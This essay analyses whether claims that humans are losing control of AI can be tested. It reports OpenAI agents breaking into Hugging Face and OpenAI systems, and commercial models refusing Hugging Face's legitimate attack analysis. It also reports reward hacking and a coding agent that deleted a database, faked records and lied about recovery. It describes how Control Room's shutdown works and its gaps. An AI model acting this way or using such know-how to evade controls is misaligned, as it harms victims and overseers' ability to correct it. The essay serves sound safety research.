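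The fullest account of the damage is the technical report OpenAI released on 26 August, which Sabin (2026) summarised in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took complete control of at least one machine. They reached passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into an account on another service OpenAI did not name. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models and data its users rely on.

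Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly with its own AI. Its staff then asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models' safety rules blocked the work, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own computers without those rules.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May one of its teams saw agents going online without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes OpenAI's officials as "caught unaware" by the hack in July.

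The agents also broke into OpenAI's network. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure, they gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud systems. In a separate test that day, a related model used material that earlier agents had left behind to gain new administrator access. Altogether, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the tool OpenAI used to watch for intruders.

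Control was missing for 22 days if one counts from the June alert to the intrusion of 19 July, or for nearly eight weeks if one counts from the first sightings in May. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected the attack, responded to it and told the public within a week.

Other companies then checked their own tests. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

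### Pauses in training

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted research jobs in which its most advanced models might execute code, according to Yicai's *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度* (2026), a Chinese news report. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in its latest models' reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* adds that the largest planned run remained on hold while smaller runs and tests continued. OpenAI was also cautious because tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking ability.

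The slowdown was brief and partial. Nolan reports that on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. According to Nolan, Anthropic also took steps to pause training while it investigated its own incidents, though both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time.

These pauses are evidence against the claim that a company can no longer stop its own training. They do not show that every company could be made to stop, or that one could bear the losses from stopping for years while its competitors continued.

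### Regained, or lucky

On one reading of these events, people lost control of some AI agents and then regained it, so the situation had not passed a point of no return. Hugging Face removed the intruder and could change the stolen passwords. OpenAI could stop the agents by halting jobs on its own computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts control as lost only if regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, so under that definition control was not lost.

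The other reading is that people regained control partly by luck. OpenAI missed the signs, and the company that raised the alarm was one of the victims. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. OpenAI says its agents were trying to complete hacking tests, but an agent trying to stay hidden might have made better use of the monitoring tool's secrets.

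The agents' behaviour may also recur. OpenAI found that it had unintentionally rewarded models for using forbidden methods in some training runs. One agent was supposed to recreate a program but instead got hold of the original, copied the answer and received a reward for success.

The run of recoveries gives limited reassurance, because the known escapes are only the ones that somebody noticed. If four escapes are known and people notice 80% of all escapes, they have missed one, but if they notice 20%, they have missed sixteen. There have also been few recoveries, and even ten out of ten would not rule out a 25% chance of failure at each attempt.

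The first reading is right about July 2026. The second is a conditional warning about later systems, and the outcome in July does little to test it, because whether a developer can stop a model depends on where the model is running. A developer can stop a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, even if the model has left code on other people's servers. Halting jobs at the developer will not be enough if the model has copied itself to computers that nobody can find.

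### "Losing control"

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who chairs the International AI Safety Report, called the incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI in *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026). The word "preview" implies that something worse will follow, not that AI is already past control. Nobody can show that this prediction is wrong, because it gives no date and doesn't describe what would count as losing control.

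The headline of RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) quotes part of a sentence about the AI industry. Bengio said that companies had a reason for warning that development was moving too quickly and "that we're losing control". He plainly agreed, and AFP reported that he thought humanity was losing control of AI. But he also said that treaties and institutions could still manage the technology, as they have managed nuclear weapons. "Losing" describes a trend, so checking the claim requires measuring control at two different times.

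Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic that same month. Revkin (2026) reprinted his announcement in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He did not think it was too late. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies to slow down, but doubted the world was on track to prevent a global race.

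Coxon's sentence is mainly about what his colleagues believe, and two of them partly confirmed it. Nolan quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. However, Hubinger's timeframe ends in 2036, about six years later than Coxon's, and two people are a small sample of everyone building AI.

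Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical answer was 5% for extinction or a similar disaster from AI and 10% for one caused by losing control of it. The comparison is loose because the survey questions set no deadline. The two survey answers are also inconsistent, since a disaster caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than an AI disaster of any kind. Different groups of researchers answered the two questions, which may explain the difference, but the inconsistency suggests that such figures depend heavily on the wording of the question.

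A dated probability is better than "could", but Hubinger's will be hard to score. Suppose that in 2026 someone finds two forecasters equally credible, one who says 10% and one who says 1%. If everybody is still alive in 2036, the first will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the odds between them move only from 50:50 to about 48:52. Ten years of survival would therefore be weak evidence against Hubinger's forecast.

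### 9 October 2027

The campaign website *The clock is running* counts down to 9 October 2027, when it estimates that AI systems will "surpass the point of recoverable human oversight". That date has not yet arrived, and the site presents it as a deadline, urging readers to sign open letters and join protests before then.

The campaigners took their figures from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025. They measure a model's hacking skill by its "hacking horizon", the length of the hacking jobs, in hours of skilled human work, that it can do half the time. They place loss of control at 3,000 hours. The forecast had the leading American project reaching 400 hours in August 2027 and 200,000 in December. If skill grows by the same percentage every day, the share of the interval that passes before it reaches 3,000 hours is:

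ln(3,000/400) / ln(200,000/400) = 2.01 / 6.21 = 0.32

The forecast gave only months, so the exact day on the clock depends on an arbitrary choice of start and end dates. From 31 August to 31 December is 122 days, and 32% of that is about 39 days, which gives 9 October. Counting from 1 August to 1 December instead gives 9 September.

The website also gives a range of dates, from February 2027 to late 2030, in case events move five times faster or slower. It lists October 2027 as the median estimate, but the forecasters have said that 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI to arrive and that their medians were somewhat later. If nothing happens on 9 October 2027, the campaigners can therefore reasonably say that the estimate has not failed, and a fair test would have to wait until the end of 2030.

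A larger problem is that the definition behind the date does not describe a point of no return. According to the website, *AI 2027* counts control as lost when an AI system can partly subvert its own data centre or copy itself out of it, and people can no longer regain control "without physically shutting everything down". Shutting everything down would be very expensive, but people could still regain control that way. *AI 2027* also has two endings, and in one of them officials rein in a dangerous system in the autumn of 2027 and people keep control.

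OpenAI's agents arguably met the first half of that definition in July 2026, fifteen months early, when they gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud. OpenAI regained control without switching everything off, so the agents did not meet the second half. Anyone assessing the claim in 2027 will need to check both halves.

| Claim | Kind | What it specifies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
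| Wiener, 1960: machines may act too fast to interrupt | Conditional warning | A cause, but no date | Borne out on a small scale |
| Open letter, 2023: people may lose control of civilization | Conditional warning, put as a question | No threshold or date for the loss | Uncheckable |
| Fudan University, 2024: AI has crossed the self-copying "red line" | Claim of passage | A threshold | Borne out in a laboratory, but reversible |
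| Altman, 2025: "past the event horizon" | Claim of passage | Nothing measurable | Uncheckable |
| Rolling Stone India, 2025: AI cannot be slowed | Claim of passage | A year | Wrong about slowing; otherwise uncheckable |
| Krueger, 2026: "Rogue AI is already here" | Claim of passage, about disobedience | Three incidents, and a way to stop AI | Borne out, but reversible |
| Bengio, 2026: a "preview" of losing control | Warning of something worse | No threshold or date | Uncheckable |
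| Coxon, 2026: AI "could kill us all" | Report of colleagues' beliefs | The end of the decade | Partly borne out about the beliefs; uncheckable about the danger |
| *The clock is running*: 9 October 2027 | Deadline claim | A threshold and a date | Undecided |

### Whom the warnings serve

On 14 September 2026 President Trump dismissed warnings about the risks of AI as "hoaxes". But both the victim and the company responsible confirmed that the July intrusion happened. Whether it is a sign of anything worse is open to argument. A sceptic has a good case that it was less sinister than it sounded, because OpenAI had been testing whether its models could hack, and that the main fault was poor containment of the test. Samuel would probably have agreed, though Wiener could have answered that he had warned about machines pursuing the purpose people gave them in places people did not intend.

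A more common charge is that talk of catastrophe helps AI companies. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, compares these companies with American cigarette makers, who from 1953 answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives draw attention to future disasters so that documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem small. In his view, talk of disasters also makes their products sound powerful and makes the companies look like the only ones able to handle them.

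Kayser-Bril's best evidence is that executives including Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter and then did not pause. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month. Kayser-Bril also points out that official documents on AI from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks. By September 2023 the Commission's president was repeating the industry's warning about extinction, and he says she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The timing fits his theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that AI improved greatly between 2021 and 2023 and officials changed their minds.

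The companies have a great deal of money at stake, but many of the people giving the warnings want things that would cost those companies dearly. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in June 2026 at a value that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing one at more than $1 trillion, according to Nolan. Krueger wants a global shutdown and suggests prosecuting anyone who builds AI that could go rogue and kill people. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development. Coxon denied that the fear was a "marketing stunt" and wrote that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, whereas a publicity campaign would require them to sound more alarmed in the press.

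Motive alone doesn't show whether a warning is true. Consultants who sold repairs for the year-2000 bug, for example, also found real faults. Motive is more useful for deciding which warnings need outside evidence. Altman's "event horizon" claim made his company's product look good, had no downside for him and can't be refuted. In its August report, OpenAI admitted to missed alerts and hacked servers in the same week that Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena about them.

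## What would a falsifiable claim of irreversibility about AI look like?

After a coding agent wiped a company's live database in 2025, it created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss and falsely told its operators that they could not roll the deletion back. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, this delayed the recovery. Engineers could test the agent's claim of irreversibility by trying to restore the data. There is no comparable test for the claim that AI has passed "the event horizon".

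### Five parts

The form proposed here for such claims has five parts: a state S to be restored, an actor A who would restore it, a time limit T, a budget B and a probability p. Put together, they make one sentence:

A cannot restore S within T for B, with a chance of success above p.

S has to be something an observer can check, such as "The database contains every record it held on Monday," unlike "AI is under control." S should also specify how long the restored state has to last, because an attacker who is locked out may get back in within hours.

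The actor, A, has to be a particular company, government or group, since each has different powers. A company can switch off its own computers, but it usually needs a court or the police to switch off anyone else's. The time limit, T, needs a starting point as well as a length. An hour from the moment an AI system first does something forbidden is much stricter than an hour from the moment a manager decides to stop it.

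B should include the damage the restoration does, as well as the wages of the people who carry it out. Turning off every data centre in a country would stop any AI system running there, but it would also stop card payments and cut off access to hospital records.

The claim needs the probability p because almost no attempt is certain to fail, so without it a critic could always answer that somebody might get lucky. If p is 1%, the claim is that success is very unlikely, while at 90% it is only that success is not reliable.

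A claim becomes bolder as T and B grow or as p shrinks. If a company stops a runaway program in ten minutes for $1 million, that also counts against the claim that it could not have done so in an hour for $10 million. A company that fails with an hour and $10 million would presumably have failed with less, but it might still succeed with a week.

### How many attempts

An early success within the limits counts against the claim. If p is 5% and the first attempt succeeds, either the claim is wrong or something with at most a 5% chance has happened. But one success in a hundred attempts would be consistent with the claim, because a 5% chance allows for about five.

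Repeated failure supports the claim, but a small p takes many failures to test. If the true chance of success were above p, the chance of n failures in a row would be below (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true chance is no higher than p, testers need:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| p | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Trying the same broken method 59 times is closer to one attempt than to 59. Testers will rarely manage more than a few dozen attempts for anything large and expensive, so anyone who sets p at 1% needs other evidence, such as an explanation of why every known method fails.

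The lack of a successful restoration is no evidence of irreversibility if nobody has attempted one, and little evidence if the attempt was half-hearted. An attempt is serious if the people making it want to succeed and are free to use all of T and B, and somebody records the plan before they start. The record prevents both sides from deciding afterwards whether the attempt counts.

Climate modellers can lower carbon dioxide in a simulation and see whether the ice returns. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a drill. The table applies the form to four cases. All the limits in it are invented, and they are there to be argued with:

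| Case | S | A | T | B | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research job at an AI company | The job produces no model output for 24 hours | OpenAI's staff on call | 1 hour from the first forbidden action | The loss of that job's work | 5% |
| Published model weights | Hired searchers cannot get a working copy | The United States and the European Union | 1 year | $1 billion | 5% |
| AI system on other people's computers | Fewer than 10 of 1,000 copies are running, for 90 days | The developer, the large cloud companies and the police of eight countries | 6 months | $200 million | 20% |
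| Hospital without AI | Doctors read 95% of urgent scans within an hour | The hospital | 14 days | $2 million | 10% |

### Stopping a research job

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for tracking and stopping the company's research jobs, including training runs. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how a job is stopped. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request.

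The 35-second maximum comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions that takes time to update, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If Control Room fails or is tampered with, the software refuses all requests until the service is back. The system covers every research job on OpenAI's most advanced models, but the company's public services have separate arrangements.

These figures count strongly against a claim that OpenAI cannot stop an ordinary research job. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or monitor decides to stop it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes a real case on 20 September, when a model got around its internet restrictions. An alert came within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours before somebody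 stopped it by hand.

The total is up to 168 minutes, and 35 seconds is about a third of 1% of that. The September case was a failure if T is set at one hour, but a success if T is set at four. A faster switch would have helped only if it had worked, and up to 15 minutes would still have passed before anyone knew there was something to stop.

A useful drill would therefore measure all times from the first forbidden action. The staff on call should not know it is coming, and some drills should take place at night. In some drills, the organisers should disable the automatic stop so that staff have to find the job and end it themselves. The organisers should also have the model start a small program on another computer beforehand, because Control Room works by refusing requests for model output and would not stop a program that makes no such requests.

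The drill should also run on full-sized equipment. After one outage of its public services, OpenAI said its engineers had tried the faulty change on a test cluster without seeing a problem. The fault appeared only in clusters above a certain size, and cached network addresses hid it until the change was already spreading to every cluster.

One success would count against the claim that OpenAI cannot stop such a job, but it would not show that OpenAI can do so reliably. By the same arithmetic as for failures, the company would need 59 successful drills in a row to be 95% confident that the stop works at least 95% of the time.

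### Withdrawing published weights

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published the weights of a model called WizardLM-2 and took them down within about a day because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the files soon put copies back online.

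This shows that deleting the original does not recall a model. It is only weak evidence that a recall would fail, because Microsoft had licensed the largest version for anyone to redistribute and does not seem to have pursued the copies. Meta tried harder in 2023, after someone leaked the weights of its first LLaMA model. Meta, which like Microsoft lacked the powers of a government, sent legal notices to websites that helped people get the files, but copies kept circulating.

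S is better defined by a search that anyone can repeat than as "no copies exist", since nobody can search every drive in the world. Suppose that a year after the recall begins, twenty hired searchers each get $10,000 and a week to obtain a working copy. If any of them succeeds, the recall has failed. If all twenty fail, the chance that a similar searcher would succeed is probably below 14%, though a spy agency might still have a copy.

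Large-scale use is easier to measure and to reverse. Suppose a million people use the model every day, and ten companies run it for 900,000 of them. The other 100,000 use small hosts or their own machines. Governments order the ten companies to stop, and a third of their customers, 300,000 people, look for the model elsewhere. If they all find it, the number of daily users falls by 60%, to 400,000.

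But the small hosts would first have to buy or rent enough computers. If one server can handle 5,000 people a day, they would need 60 more. At $300,000 each, these would cost $18 million, and investigators could look for purchases of that size. The claim that nobody can recall the files is therefore probably right for any popular model, but it would probably still be possible to sharply reduce the model's use.

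Which claim matters depends on the harm, as it does with other files. A criminal who wants help breaking into a bank needs only one copy of a model, while someone selling an AI companion to millions of teenagers needs far more computing power and is easier to find.

### Removing a system from other people's computers

Nobody has had to remove a self-spreading AI system from thousands of computers, but investigators have often tried to remove botnets, which are networks of infected computers that obey a criminal's instructions. The results of several of those attempts were measured.

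In October 2020 Microsoft and its partners attacked TrickBot, a botnet used to steal bank passwords and deliver ransomware. The operators set up 59 new servers during the operation. Microsoft reported that it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified, or 94%. TrickBot was still infecting computers the following year.

Police in eight countries did better against Emotet in January 2021. They took over its servers and used them to send the infected computers a file with a timer, which removed the program in April. Researchers saw Emotet spreading again in November, less than ten months after the takeover. The operation would count as a success if S had required 90 days without Emotet, but as a failure if S had required a year.

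Conficker, a worm that began to spread in 2008, shows that cutting off a worm's commands does not clean the computers it has infected. A group of companies and researchers took over the web addresses through which it received instructions, and its makers abandoned it. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found that nearly a million computers were still infected six years later. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference.

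An escaped AI system would be harder to remove than a botnet in one way, because each copy could carry the whole model and there would be no central server for the police to take over. But it would be easier to remove in another way, because a large model needs expensive chips, and somebody has to pay for a copy running on a rented server. Conficker survived on old home computers whose owners noticed nothing.

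Responders could practise on harmless programs that cannot copy themselves. Organisers could place 1,000 of these on rented servers around the world, with the owners' consent. The responders would know how the programs behave but not where they are. If they found 94% of them, as Microsoft did with TrickBot's servers, 60 would be left, six times the limit in the table. If a real system doubled every week, 60 copies would grow back to 1,000 in just over four weeks.

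### Running a hospital without AI

People can also lose the ability to work without an AI system, even one that has always followed instructions. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused part of the fall, but a hospital would want to know about such a decline before it needed to switch the AI off.

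Accidental outages are usually too short to test whether dependence on AI is reversible. OpenAI described one that affected several of its models for about 30 minutes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital receives 400 scans a day and its doctors can read only 300 of them without AI. After half an hour without AI, the hospital would have about two unread scans, and nobody would notice. After 14 days, it would have 1,400. The hospital would need four more radiologists, each reading 25 scans a day, just to stop the backlog from growing, so its recovery time depends mainly on how quickly it can hire them.

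Long outages are more informative. In May 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Ireland's public health service, which then shut down all of its systems. Four months later it had restored 1,075 of 1,087 applications. The claim in the table is about how long people would take to manage without the computers, which these figures don't measure.

To measure that, a hospital could plan to switch off its AI, perhaps in one department first, and keep it ready in case a patient was in danger. Each day, the hospital would record the share of urgent scans that doctors read within an hour. The recovery time would be the number of days until that share reached 95%. Since one hospital could not repeat this 29 times, 29 similar hospitals could each do it once, which would test a claim about hospitals of that kind.

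After an outage, OpenAI said it was planning regular "disaster recovery drills" to restore its services faster. Customers would need a different kind of drill, in which the service stays off, to test whether they could manage without it.

British regulators already require banks to do something similar for technology in general. A bank must set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the most disruption the service can bear, and show that it can stay within that limit. When testing this, a bank could include the loss of its AI and measure how many suspicious payments its staff still caught. A ministry could count how many benefit claims its officials decided correctly in a week without AI.

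### Two vague claims, rewritten

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, wrote that the attack on Hugging Face had raised fears that the AI industry "was losing control". "The industry" is many companies and "was losing" sets no time, so the claim needs one actor and a date. A testable version would be:

One falsifiable claim of irreversibility would be that, at the end of 2027, OpenAI's staff will have at most a 90% chance of stopping a misbehaving research job within one hour of its first forbidden action while losing only that job's work.

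Here p is high because people fear that control will become unreliable, and few think it will vanish altogether. Somebody would have to run the same test at the end of 2026 to show that control was being lost and had not simply been poor all along. If OpenAI failed the test in 2027, a further claim could be about whether it could get back above 90% within six months.

Rolling Stone India's statement that AI was "no longer possible to ignore or slow down" can be rewritten in the same way:

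If a law ordered the United States government to halve the computing power that American companies use to train new models and keep it there for six months, the government would have at most a 10% chance of doing so within a year of the order and for less than $300 billion in lost output.

This version is about whether the government could slow AI down if it decided to. Many people who repeat the original claim may mean that no government will decide to, which needs a different test.

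### A question for forecasters

Forecasters can bet on a claim only if they first agree on what will settle it. For the claim about OpenAI, they could bet on whether its staff will stop fewer than 18 of 20 research jobs within one hour in unannounced drills during 2027.

- The source is a report by an outside evaluator who chose the jobs and timed the drills, published by 31 March 2028.
- The clock starts at the first forbidden action in the logs. A job counts as stopped if it produces no further model output for 24 hours and nothing it started is still running.
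- The answer is yes if OpenAI stopped 17 or fewer in time, and no if it stopped 18 or more.
- If there is no report, or fewer than 20 drills took place, the question is void.

The last rule matters most. Without it, a company could produce a comforting "no" by never holding a drill.

The result would settle the bet, but it would not always show whether the claim behind it was true. If the true chance of success were 90%, OpenAI would stop 17 or fewer about a third of the time by chance. It would stop 15 or fewer only about 4% of the time, so a result that low would be good evidence that control was unreliable.

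Published forecasting questions about AI disasters tend to cover damage but not whether people could undo it. One on the website Metaculus is whether an AI malfunction will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of economic damage before 2032. It has a date and two thresholds, and news reports could settle it. But like Stix and colleagues' dollar threshold, it would not count a harmless system that nobody could ever remove.

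Extinction is irreversible, but nobody could be rewarded afterwards for forecasting it correctly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which participants estimated the chance that AI would reduce the world's population below 5,000 by 2100. The typical answer was 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, and 3% among AI specialists. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score these answers, so they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say, which measures how well forecasters know one another's opinions. Twenty drills in 2027 would concern a much smaller matter than extinction, but they would produce evidence within about a year.

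### Watching for the approach

Between tests, people can look for signs that a threshold is getting closer. During the Cold War, American intelligence officers listed what an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as moving troops or stockpiling equipment, and watched for those signs. In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed using this method, called indications and warning, to watch for loss of control of AI.

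The method separates an indicator, something to watch for, from an indication, evidence that it has happened. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues chose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. A company can detect unauthorised acquisition of resources by looking for unexpected network connections or requests for permission. Scheming is harder to detect because it means hiding a goal behind good behaviour, so the most successful cases would leave the least evidence.

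They then defined a scale, which they call five warning levels although it runs from 0 to 5:

| Level | What observers have found |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications in research or controlled tests only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that form a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
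| 5 | Compromised control mechanisms, ineffective corrections, and large-scale harm with few ways to contain it |

The scale requires observers to decide beforehand what would alarm them, which most people who talk about losing control have not done. But it is harder to apply than it looks. The July agents were in a test, which suggests Level 1, but they broke into another company's working systems, which suggests a higher level. Level 4 lists four criteria but doesn't specify whether all are required. The deletion of the database alone could count as deception, concealment and harm, although engineers contained the damage.

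Levels 1 to 3 depend mostly on the number and location of incidents. If ten times as many people use AI agents next year, incidents could become widespread even if each agent is safer. Only Level 5 involves recovery, and its terms "ineffective" and "limited" have no figures attached. An observer could replace them with a claim in the five-part form, for example that with six months and $200 million, the developer and the large cloud companies would have at most a 20% chance of getting an escaped system below ten running copies.

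Recovery time would be a better early warning. If staff needed 20 minutes to stop a job in one year's drills, two hours the next year and a day the year after, the trend would be alarming even if they had succeeded every time. Governments track nuclear breakout time in a similar way, without having to predict whether a country will decide to build a bomb.

### Objections

The most serious objection is that the worst claims can be refuted but never confirmed in time. If nobody could ever remove a hostile AI system, people would learn this only by failing until it was too late to act on it. The five-part form does not solve this problem, but it lets people test smaller claims first, starting with the claim that one company could not stop a system within an hour and moving up to the claim that several governments could not do so within six months. If the smaller claims begin to hold, people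 have reason to take the larger ones seriously before they can be tested. This helps only if control weakens gradually. If an AI system went from easy to impossible to stop within a week, the previous week's drills would be falsely reassuring.

A capable adversary could cause a similar failure. A program planted for a drill does not try to hide, but an escaped AI system might, and leading models can often recognise when they are being tested. Success in a drill is therefore weak evidence about a real escape, but failure is much stronger evidence, since a team that cannot find 60 harmless programs is unlikely to find 60 that are avoiding it. Organisers can narrow the gap by hiring skilled hackers to play the escaped system, and by timing real incidents the same way they time drills.

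Companies will also learn to game the test. They could choose jobs that are easy to stop, warn the staff informally, or start the clock at the decision, which would turn September's 168 minutes into about 35 seconds. Writing a threshold down in advance is therefore not enough if the company also decides whether it has been crossed. Outside evaluators can prevent most of this gaming by choosing the jobs, reading the logs and publishing every result.

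OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy, is an example. The company promised that if a model reached a level of risk it calls critical, it would "halt further development" until it had specified the safeguards needed. For hacking, that level includes carrying out a completely new attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal and no human guidance. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that, after the attack on Hugging Face, some experts thought OpenAI's models might already have reached that level. There is plenty of room to argue about what counts as completely new or well-defended, and the promise has no force if the company reads those terms narrowly.

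Political will is harder to measure than technical capacity, and it changes faster. In August, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. In late September OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months and said it expected to do so again. That same week, Condon reports, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A single figure for whether AI can be stopped would hide all of this, but the two parts can be separated:

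P(stopped) = P(someone orders it) × P(it works if ordered)

If there is a 10% chance that a government will order a shutdown and a 90% chance that the shutdown would work, the chance that AI is stopped is 9%. The chance is also 9% if the order is 90% likely but the shutdown would work only 10% of the time. Campaigners should try to change politicians' minds in the first case and ask engineers for a better shutdown mechanism in the second. Drills can measure the chance that a shutdown would work. Forecasters can estimate the chance of an order, as long as their question specifies a date.

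The last objection is that demanding testable claims could silence people who are right. When Chargaff warned in 1976 that nobody could recall a new form of life, he gave no time limit or budget, so an editor who required testable claims might have cut the warning. Yet a company with a strong motive to remove an escaped grass from Oregon has tried for more than ten years and failed. People who see a danger early often have the least data, and employees of AI companies may not be free to publish the data they have.

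A verdict of "uncheckable" does not mean "false". An untestable warning about a very large harm can justify taking precautions or designing a test. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should be enough to make loss of control a national priority, and one can accept that argument without first confirming the outcome. The five-part form is most useful as a set of questions for people who can answer them. A researcher who resigns from an AI company cannot run twenty drills there, but could name the kind of job that staff would struggle to stop and the hour of the night when they would struggle most. The company or a regulator could then test whether staff can stop such a job at that hour.
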